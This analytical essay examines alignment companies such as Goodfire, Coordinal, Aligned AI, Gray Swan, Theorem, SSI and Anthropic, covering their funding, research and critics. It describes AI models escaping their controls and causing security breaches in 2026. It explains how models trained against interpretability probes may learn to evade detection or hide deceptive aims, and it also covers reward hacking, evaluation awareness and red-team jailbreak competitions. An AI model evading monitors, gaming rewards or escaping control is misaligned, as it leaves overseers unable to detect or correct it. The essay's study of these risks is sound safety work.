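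McGrath concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as writing a second set of answers in plain English. Intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example separately. This would matter most when a model learns something nobody anticipated. Owain Evans, who had served on Ought's board, and his colleagues have shown that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. McGrath imagines a language model that monitors every training step and selects which lessons to keep based on a written constitution.

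Goodfire is a long way from that. McGrath says its techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours, and he calls its way of breaking down a gradient "somewhat hacky". The method also depends on knowing what the parts of a model mean, and those meanings can drift during training.

### A test on false statements

Goodfire's first full experiment used a simpler technique. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, a small model that Google lets anyone download, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

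Checking such answers is expensive. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in a sample of Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether each was supported. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that take Gemma's activations as input, to predict Gemini's findings. One probe found the claims, and another estimated how likely each was to be false. The second probe scored a random false claim as more doubtful than a random supported one 94% of the time, which shows that Gemma's activations held a good deal of information about which of its statements were unreliable.

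When the probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. A response also had to be readable and on topic to earn a high reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 of the 360 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini to score the same responses would have cost about $344,000.

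The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. At each flagged claim it generated 32 responses and used the probes to choose among them. Prasad and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
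| Corrections and withdrawals resolve the flagged claims | 13% |

Training the model accounted for only part of the reduction in false claims. The original model, with the same monitoring and with its own corrections inserted into its answers, already cut false claims by roughly 31%, about half of the full effect. The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims that the trained model made, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those.

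Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so the gains did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would go unnoticed. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also found that repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer break down.

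### Why critics want interpretability kept for testing

Some people in AI safety call training on a model's internal signals "the most forbidden technique". They fear that a model punished whenever a detector finds bad reasoning may learn to reason in ways the detector can't see, so developers would no longer know what passing the check means. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread about the Series B, one commenter described Goodfire as a lab whose "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

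Suppose a developer trains 100 models, and 20 of them secretly pursue their own aims. A detector flags 16 of the 20 and no honest models. If the developer uses the detector only as a test and discards those 16, then 84 models remain, of which 4, or about 5%, are dishonest. Suppose the developer instead trains the 16 until the detector no longer flags them, and half become honest while the other half learn to evade it. Training has reduced the number of dishonest models from 20 to 12, but all 100 models now pass, so the developer has no warning about the remaining 12. If 15 of the 16 had become honest, only 5% of the models would be dishonest, about the same as with testing alone.

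The dispute therefore depends largely on how often training removes a fault rather than just hiding it. Using the detector only for testing doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a developer who retrains and retests until a model passes also selects for models that fool the test, though much more slowly.

The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* pointed out that choosing among the parts of a gradient, as Goodfire does, is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but it left open whether this difference makes the technique safe. In the replies, one reader compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another argued that the technique would help only if people could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they did not understand.

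Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, pointing out that several safety groups had already worked on the subject. Nanda did not know whether frontier labs should use such methods, but thought it a clear mistake not to find out. A commenter replied that the objection was narrower, that Goodfire intended to charge frontier labs for help training on internal signals. The person who answered that comment doubted that this was the plan and noted that McGrath had said similar things.

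Companies find it harder to separate research from sales in practice than in argument. A university group that studied the technique and found it dangerous could publish a warning. Goodfire could do the same, but it had just told investors that intentional design was one of its two main lines of business.

### The frozen copy

Goodfire's main safeguard in the hallucination experiment was to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training wrote corrections, the frozen copy processed them, and the probes scored the frozen copy's activations. This prevents the most direct form of reward hacking, in which the model in training changes its own activations to get a better score while writing the same false sentence. With a frozen copy, the same sentence always gets the same score, so the model can raise its reward only by writing something different.

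The trained model might still learn to write false sentences that the probes on the frozen copy fail to flag. To check whether training had made the reward probes less reliable, Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 responses. The share of claims that the model successfully corrected or withdrew was essentially the same as with the frozen copy. McGrath adds that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of training.

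This is evidence against the view that training on an internal signal always destroys it. But the comparison of the two sets of activations came from one training run of a small model, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the result. The experiment also dealt with a fault that outsiders can check. If a probe wrongly approves a false date, a web search can expose the mistake, but if it wrongly approves a model that is hiding its aims, researchers may have nothing to check the probe against and so be unable to tell that it failed. The experiment is a good reason to try the method on models deliberately trained to deceive, where researchers know the right answer, but a weak reason to use it on a frontier model.

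For models that matter more, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. A tool that runs at every training step has to be fast and use little compute, whereas a developer has time for a slow and thorough examination before release. But McGrath admits that the tools may share assumptions, such as superposition, which would make the second set less independent and might let a model that learned to get round one set get round both.

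### From the gradient to the data

Goodfire's published work during the spring and summer was broader than its critics had feared. In late February its engineers described how to record activations from a trillion-parameter model. In June the company published research on why larger models learn more and on a way to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested would defeat most safety tests, so the work on detecting this awareness is clearly alignment research. In May the company also obtained SOC 2 Type II, a security certification that large businesses often require of their suppliers.

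Another June post was about predicting what training data will teach a model before training begins. In September, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its language models and their training data, described an application. Goodfire's researchers studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They predicted how the model's behaviour would change, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the training's general improvement.

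Repairing the data should worry critics less than rewarding a model through a probe. The developers change the examples once, or a few times, and can read what they changed. The model isn't rewarded at each training step for scoring well on a detector. Critics could still object if a developer kept editing the data until a particular detector stopped flagging problems, but that would be slow, and anyone could inspect the edited examples afterwards.

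### Cammarata's case that networks are already legible

In October 2026 Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, who had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, disputed the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. In his 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the field's best-known examples of confusing neurons, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. He called this a working hypothesis.

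The most famous of those examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. A second example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which the network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later use. Cammarata has since concluded that no later part of the network uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

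He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements meant to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's, although the two networks had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a small network should pack unrelated concepts together, but his small networks had coarser neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for many types of car.

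The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each counts as a pole.) An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

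Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these detections were unrelated, but its training history shows how each grew out of the one before.

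According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another thought it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

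Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things. Saying that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* is much easier than explaining how it works with thousands of others to produce a sentence about shipwrecks. The 90% also depends on judgements about how many weak responses to count and what to accept as a single job. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as trained ones is a reason for caution here too, because people and language models can often find a plausible theme in whatever they are shown. A model of this size has more than a million neurons, so an unexplained 2–4% leaves tens of thousands where something important could be happening.

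The retrained image model is the strongest part of the case because it changes the architecture while keeping size and data constant. If the result carries over to language models, researchers could skip the autoencoder and its reconstruction errors. That would help intentional design, which depends on knowing what a model's parts mean, but it would also make much of Goodfire's earlier autoencoder work less valuable. A company interested only in defending its existing tools would have had little reason to fund months of this research or give the results away.

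### OpenAI and a price of $5 billion

During the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents built by leading companies escaped their controls and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The talks also covered a possible partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

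Five billion dollars is four times the February valuation. If Goodfire had issued no further shares, the Series B investors' $150 million would have become $600 million within a year. The Series A investors had paid $50 million for about a quarter of the company, which the Series B diluted to about 22%, so they would have received $1.1 billion, or 22 times what they paid. Anthropic was one of them, so it would have profited from its rival's purchase of Goodfire.

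No other alignment research company had seemed so close to giving venture investors the return they hope for. The likely buyer was a frontier lab, which wanted the company because the lab's own systems had gone wrong. This supports the view that alignment skills can be worth a lot of money before they produce a large business. But the return would have come from handing the research to one of the companies whose models most need outside checking.

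OpenAI would then have decided whether Goodfire's staff kept publishing, whether they kept working with Arc and the Mayo Clinic, and whether to use intentional design on its own models. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could have weighed these effects against the price. But the sale would have gained billions for the shareholders, including the founders and probably most of the staff.

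### Checking OpenAI's models from inside

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside researchers independently evaluate how well it has aligned its models and how well its safeguards and monitoring systems work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups for the pilot: Goodfire, Apollo Research, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

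OpenAI has engaged Goodfire to assess models, not to train them, which fits its critics' wish for interpretability to serve as an independent test of frontier models. The work is also more directly relevant to alignment than a DNA model or a picture editor. Marius Hobbhahn had predicted a drift away from the frontier labs, and Goodfire's 2025 partners seemed to confirm it, but by late 2026 the company was working with one of the largest labs.

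Its independence is harder to judge. An assessor that has discussed selling itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A Goodfire employee who holds 0.1% of the shares has $1.25 million on paper at the February valuation and would have $5 million at OpenAI's reported price. A severe report might make another offer less likely, or more likely if OpenAI wanted to hire the people who had found the problem. Outsiders would have trouble telling how much either possibility had influenced the work. METR and Transluce have no shares to sell, so their staff wouldn't make a fortune from a takeover, though they could still want to keep their access to OpenAI's models or be hired by OpenAI.

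Anthropic's stake creates a conflict in the other direction, since a harsh verdict on OpenAI's models could help one of Goodfire's shareholders. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts may deal with the simplest cases, such as an assessor who owns shares in a competitor, but they are less suited to a company whose value depends on how several frontier labs see it. Using four assessors is a better protection. If Goodfire overlooked a fault that METR or Transluce found with other methods, it would damage its reputation and lose future customers.

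Working with OpenAI may also influence which questions Goodfire's researchers choose. It gives them access to models far more capable than Gemma 3 12B, in which signs of deception or evaluation awareness are more likely to appear and matter more. But OpenAI, under pressure after a summer of breaches, will mostly want to know what its current models are doing and how to stop them. Cammarata spent months working with a retrained image model, and the work did not address any customer's question. Goodfire will find such work harder to justify if its best interpretability researchers are needed on site at OpenAI.

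## Smaller alignment companies and their search for a market

Most alignment companies have far less money than Goodfire. Coordinal Research raised $125,000 from investors, worked for about 18 months on software to do AI safety research, and stopped in early 2026 before it had a product other people could use. Aligned AI, Leap Labs, Gray Swan and Theorem also set out to make AI safer, and each looked for customers in a different market.

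### Coordinal's automated researcher

Ronak Mehta, a machine learning engineer who had just finished a training programme in safety research, began the project in autumn 2024. Jacques Thibodeau joined early in 2025. They had met at an incubator for AI safety organisations. They raised an initial $10,000 through a proposal on Manifund.

The founders wanted researchers to be able to request a repeat of a published experiment with one change. The system would set up an isolated computer, gather background material, write the code and run the experiment. It would then return a report and a record of its steps for the researcher to check. Mehta expected AI to speed up all research and thought it would be better if safety research benefited early.

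The plan included work on a real alignment problem. Current models write out their reasoning, which makes automated research easier to follow, but it may not match what happens inside the model. Thibodeau's *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research* asked for a grant to work on this problem.

In the first half of 2025 the founders worked on applications to a British government research agency, Open Philanthropy and two smaller funders, without success. They also could not decide whether to be a nonprofit or a company. At one point they told a funder they were becoming a nonprofit, but it was too late for that funding round and they would have had to apply again in the next.

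That April, an investor who had earlier turned down both founders put in $125,000 together with some others. The contract was a "most favoured nation" SAFE, which lets the investor claim any better terms the company later offers on another SAFE. Mehta then registered a Delaware corporation in one day. Grantmakers had been slow to reply, and both founders thought only a company could raise larger sums quickly.

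The investment was small, though it felt large. More than half of it went to computing and contractors. The remaining $60,000 or so would have paid two people $5,000 a month each for six months, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In September 2025 Coordinal joined a start-up accelerator and began work on tools for supervising AI agents, which looked easier to sell. According to Mehta, all the safety founders there learned that strong venture funding would mean giving up much of their safety plans. Coordinal's two founders separated in October. Mehta returned to the original idea with a new co-founder and no commercial aims, but they too separated in late January 2026. Both separations were friendly but took time and legal work.

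Mehta then tried to prove that the system worked by testing it on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the nonprofit METR. The starting code for each task scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, Coordinal raised its average score from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding outliers. The underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed the same, so the gain came from the software around it. The system reliably produced real solutions on six of the tasks, without exploiting flaws in the scoring. It clearly beat the reference solution on only three, so a few high scores must have lifted the average.

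The product had bigger problems. A friend who tried it in February could not work out how to use it. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had asked for a budget to automate research replication. Mehta proposed $1 million for a year, to cover three engineers or researchers, some contractors, a part-time operations manager and $250,000 of computing. The funder declined in April, citing a lack of research experience.

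By then much of the software had lost its value. Anthropic had released Claude Code, a programming agent that did what Coordinal's first system had done, and later versions could also run several agents at once, as Mehta's tool did. Newer models matched or beat the RE-Bench scores. Anthropic was also automating safety research. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained other models, without step-by-step direction, to reduce common alignment failures such as deception.

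Under the SAFE, Mehta could stop without owing the investors anything. Their contract remains in force in case the company starts again.

### One large funder, or security software

Mehta concluded more broadly from this that safety research goes unfunded, however much the field needs it, if it suits neither investors nor the main nonprofit funder. In Mehta's account, investors who consider for-profit safety work mostly fund security middleware, which is software that sits between an AI model and the business using it and blocks attacks or mistakes. Nonprofit founders have to convince what is in effect one big funder.

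The claim about nonprofits is too strong for research projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants from a coalition with £27 million to give. Even if all the money went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, well below the budget that Mehta sent to Coefficient Giving. A founder who wants to pay a whole team for a year still has few funders to approach.

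There is good evidence that investors like security. RunSybil, whose AI agents break into companies' software to find weak points, raised $40 million in March 2026 in a round led by Khosla Ventures (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*). That is 320 times what Coordinal raised, although RunSybil also had a clearer product.

Mehta blamed the funding system only in part. Mehta often ran the organisation, did the research and built the cloud systems alone. The RE-Bench results would have been easy to show to funders, but they came six to ten months later than they could have because Mehta had saved money early on and put effort into the platform. Mehta also suspected that small grants can do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for enough work to show whether the idea is any good.

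### Aligned AI and a coin in the wrong place

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. They worked on value extrapolation, the problem of getting an AI system to extend its values correctly from familiar situations to new ones. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong called a solution "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment.

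Gorman explained why they had chosen to form a company. Armstrong used to say that OpenAI and DeepMind would build alignment research into their own systems, and Gorman would ask about everybody else. Gorman compared the future product to bridge-design software, which engineers would buy even without regulation because they want their bridges to stay up.

Aligned AI's founders meant to sell "alignment as a service" for limited AI systems first, so that the service would be widely used before anyone built a much more capable system. Readers of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) were interested but doubtful. One worried that problems with existing systems would distract the company from the harder problems of future systems. Another asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and at roughly what cost, and Armstrong referred the reader to Gorman. A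 third thought customers would more readily buy a package that also dealt with bias and privacy, and the founders agreed.

Their best-known result came from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so two goals earn exactly the same reward:

R = 1 for getting the coin

R′ = 1 for reaching the right-hand end

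An agent that has learned R′ seems to perform perfectly until someone moves the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels, then tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. In some levels it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the far wall.

Aligned AI's method, ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without any reward. It compared them with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to R and R′. A person then looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the right goal, and the agent trained a little more with it. A "prudent" version skipped this human choice and pursued the average of the two goals.

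| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The gain is real, since the standard agent did barely better than one that always moved right. But it falls far short of solving the problem, despite the paper's subtitle. The best version still missed the coin in 28% of levels, though monsters and pits may account for some of those failures. It also needed a hint from a person and some time in the new levels. The game has two obvious goals, but a household robot or a language model could have learned any number of wrong ones, and a person would find it much harder to choose among them from pictures. Armstrong told Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, that the company wanted ACE to find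 the right goal the first time it encountered something new. A self-driving car would need this ability because it can't safely learn by trial and error around pedestrians.

Kahn also reported that Aligned AI had raised $730,000 from individual investors at a valuation of $24 million. The investment bought about 3% of the company and would pay three people $200,000 a year each for 15 months. Gorman hoped to sell ACE for use in robots and in moderating online forums, and had applied for a patent. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers could read about the result but not build on the method.

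Aligned AI's products were more modest than its plan. *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI* lists a tool that measures gender bias in language models, another that makes their output neutral, and a free filter for jailbreak prompts. It mentions a prize for the bias tools but no customers. In January 2025, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues published an improved filter in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* and released the code. The filter asks a second language model several times whether a prompt looks dangerous. This is useful safety work, but it protects a model against hostile users, whereas value extrapolation was supposed to help when a model has learned the wrong thing without any hostile user involved.

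### Leap Labs and its side quest

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs in 2023 to build an interpretability engine that would work on any kind of model. A user would put in a model, preferably with its training data, and get back an understandable explanation of what it had learned. *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup* (2023) promised to put "a safety-focussed interpretability system in the pipeline of every leading AI lab". The company also wanted to slow down dangerous general-purpose systems by exposing their weaknesses and, as what it called "an important side quest", to speed up narrow systems that help scientists.

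Donors funded Leap Labs before venture investors did. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* (2023) records a $195,000 grant that April, made in the expectation that commercial uses would later sustain the research, and Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* records a further $230,000. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* also lists a $3 million seed round from the venture fund Speedinvest. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, a page on the fund's own jobs site, supports the connection but gives no amount. Because Leap took both grants and equity, its experience counts against a strict division between grants for nonprofits and equity for companies.

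Leap planned to charge for access to the engine but give some researchers free or cheap use. A reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement questioned the scientific side project. The reader argued that basic insights into how models work help people build stronger AI as well as safer AI, and that interpretability had so far taught scientists very little. Leap replied that it would study only narrow models, and gave examples of discoveries from medicine and mathematics. The reader agreed that narrow models were not dangerous but thought the methods might still be useful for more dangerous ones.

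Within a few years the side project had become Leap's business. *The Discovery Engine* describes the system Leap now sells, which trains a neural network on a scientist's data and then uses interpretability to extract the patterns the network has found. Given measurements from a few hundred fields, for instance, it might find that a fertiliser raises yields only in acid soil after a wet spring, a combination a researcher might never have thought to test. The company's profile for The AI Conference names farming and materials science as its first markets. Leap expected farming to lead to the larger drug industry, because the data are similar and some companies work in both.

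Goodfire made a similar move into science but kept publishing research on language models, whereas Leap's newer writing is about science. *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, a post on Leap's blog, calls faster discovery "the real promise of AI". The post also gives sound advice on interpretability, such as testing a method on artificial data with a known pattern before trusting it on real data. Korznikov and colleagues used the same kind of check to expose the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Leap's methods may therefore still be of some use to alignment researchers, but the company no longer presents itself as a supplier of safety tools to the leading labs.

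### Gray Swan and the paid attack

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. They founded Gray Swan to turn that research into products, so its original aim was already close to something businesses buy.

*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes the company's three connected products. Arena is an ongoing competition in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. It has produced over a million records of realistic attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the other two products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system before release, and Cygnal monitors the system in use and blocks dangerous behaviour according to rules the customer sets.

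The company had more than 20 customers by May 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and raised $40 million in a Series A that month. Eleven recent system cards, the reports labs publish about the safety of new models, cite its tests.

Both lead investors justified their investment on security grounds. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* argues that ordinary security software looks for inputs already known to be harmful, while an attacker who probes an AI model can find new ones, increasingly with the help of another model. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* says poor security keeps businesses from using AI agents they would otherwise want. If Madrona is right, Gray Swan makes AI safer to use but also brings more money to the companies that build AI, which is the trade-off that worries critics of for-profit safety work.

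Gray Swan still publishes a good deal. Its *Latest News* includes the results of a large public test of AI agents with the UK's AI Security Institute, and a study with Stanford in which AI agents did better than most professionals at finding security holes. In May 2025 the company also announced a public competition called the Dangerous Reasoning Arena.

Most of this work concerns what an attacker can make a model do. It reveals less about whether a model would deceive its users without an attacker. Gray Swan also tests models for labs that are its customers, so readers of a system card need details of the tests to judge whether they were hard enough.

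### Theorem and code that nobody reads

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal founded Theorem in 2025 because AI was starting to write more code than people could check. In *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, Gross told VentureBeat that unless oversight becomes much cheaper, "we will end up deploying systems we don't control".

Theorem's answer is formal verification, which starts from a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. For a program that replaces a slower one, the specification can be very short:

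for every permitted input x, new(x) = old(x)

Unlike ordinary tests, a proof covers every value of x, and a small, well-understood program can check each step of it. An AI model may write both the new program and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because a false proof fails the check. This makes the method unusually attractive for alignment, since it would work even on code from a deceptive model.

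Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Engineers often had to write eight lines of proof for each line of code, and Gross estimates that an earlier project on web encryption took 15 person-years. Theorem uses AI to write the proofs and concentrates the checking on the most important parts of a program. In one demonstration, its system translated 1,276 problems from one proof language to another and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The company thinks this would have taken people 2.7 years of work.

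StartupIntros (2026) dates Theorem's $6 million seed round to 29 January 2026. The round was led by Khosla Ventures, which backed RunSybil two months later, and included funds with an interest in AI safety. Theorem then had four employees, and its customers were in AI labs, chip design and high-speed computing. One customer had a 1,500-page technical standard and an unreliable program that handled 10 megabits of data a second. Theorem reduced the standard to a specification of a few hundred lines, and its system wrote 16,000 lines of code that ran 100 times as fast. The customer deployed the code without reading it, relying on an automated comparison with the specification.

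A person still has to read those few hundred lines, and a mistake there carries over into everything the system writes. The method also can't solve the central problem of alignment, because nobody knows how to write an exact specification of "do what people intend" for a general assistant. It can limit the damage from a misaligned model whose code goes into a bank or a power grid, if someone can specify what that code should do.

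Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* presents the company as a research lab, and Theorem has not yet moved away from its founding aim to suit its customers. According to VentureBeat, its approach also found a bug that testing at Anthropic had missed, so the frontier labs have a use for it too.

### Which aims survived

Mehta's lesson about investors holds up fairly well. Gray Swan, which sells security, raised far more than the other four, and Gross also presents verified software as a defence against hackers. But Gray Swan and Theorem raised their money in 2026, when investors were putting much more into AI than in 2023, and Gray Swan's founders already had frontier labs as customers. Leap, which works on scientific discovery rather than security software, is an exception.

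Companies kept their original aims when customers already had a mild form of the problem the founders feared. Theorem can serve businesses that can't review their AI's code while working on much the same problem for society, which couldn't review the work of a superhuman programmer. Robot makers also want machines that behave sensibly in new places, but Aligned AI could offer them only a result from a video game. It had raised far too little money to test whether the method worked on anything larger.

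The frontier labs were the customers that mattered most to these companies' original aims, and they mainly buy what they can't easily make themselves. Gray Swan can offer them 15,000 outside attackers and an assessment that carries more weight because it comes from outside the lab. Leap wanted to sell them interpretability, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind had their own interpretability teams. Coordinal's tools overlapped with a product Anthropic was building for itself. Theorem could face the same problem if the labs' own models become good enough at writing proofs.

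## Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic: safety companies that raised billions

Anthropic, one of the frontier labs these small companies hope to sell to, began as a safety research company. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026, shortly before it went public. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which is three years younger, has raised at least $3 billion without selling anything, roughly ten times as much as Conjecture, Elicit, Goodfire and the smaller companies combined. SSI and Anthropic both build powerful AI as well as trying to make it safe, so they are not close models for a small research firm. But they can show whether product pressure goes away when a company has plenty of money.

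### SSI's promise to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They told investors that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses human intelligence without endangering people. The company promised on its website that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

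The promise removes one source of product pressure, because SSI has no customers to ask its researchers for urgent fixes or draw the company towards drug development, as happened at Elicit. But without customers it has no income, so investors have to pay for everything until the company is sold or goes public. Those who bought shares at a valuation of $32 billion would need it to reach $320 billion to make ten times their money, and more if their shares were diluted. To reach that valuation, SSI would have to come close to its goal, or persuade a buyer or the stock market that it was about to.

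| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | Greenoaks Capital |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

The first two rounds total $3 billion. However, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, cites the data company PitchBook's estimate that SSI had raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal. If the estimate is right, SSI has raised a large amount of money without announcing it.

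SSI needs these sums for computing, not salaries. It had about 50 employees in mid-2025, and even at $1 million each per year, $3 billion would pay them for 60 years. The Nvidia investment is meant to increase SSI's computing tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

Sutskever thinks that making today's language models larger brings diminishing returns, because they generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations, and he is looking for a different way for machines to learn. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that he is expanding now because SSI has research worth scaling up and needs a very large computer to do it. Nvidia invested after a rare look at that research. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. It has no customers of its own, but it has become an important user of Nvidia's product and, under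 the deal, will also help Nvidia develop its computing platforms.

The founders have kept control of the company so far. Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, and Sutskever refused. A founder who wants to continue the research can therefore turn down a rich buyer, at least while other investors are eager to pay. But Meta still hired Gross, one of the three founders and then the chief executive, that summer, and Sutskever took over his job.

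SSI has done much worse on published research. Its work was still secret in July 2026, two years after the company started, so alignment researchers elsewhere had no method to use or result to check. Secrecy may be sensible if the work would help others build dangerous systems. But it also means Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, has seen evidence about SSI's progress that independent safety researchers have not.

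The promise to sell nothing may not last either. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to show a product. The newspaper's Hebrew report, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* by גלעד (2026), describes the product as a way around the limited memory of existing models, which would let a model adapt to each user in real time. Such a product would be useful to almost anyone who uses AI, but it hardly seems to be a finished superintelligence. It would also raise a safety problem, because a model that keeps adapting after release may stop behaving as it did when its developer tested it.

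### How Anthropic became a frontier lab

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first round of $124 million in May 2021. The money was for research on making large models more reliable and easier to understand. FTX was the next large investor, in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares.

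Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model by the summer of 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. Amazon and Google then invested billions of dollars and supplied much of the computing power for larger models. By 2024 Claude was competing with OpenAI's best models, and in 2025 Anthropic began selling Claude Code, its programming agent. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

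Not all of this is mission drift, because Anthropic's founders had always meant to build advanced AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who compared Anthropic's legal documents, found that its stated public benefit in 2021 was already "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". Later versions changed only what the AI was for, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. Since 2021, the company has built more AI and more people have paid to use it.

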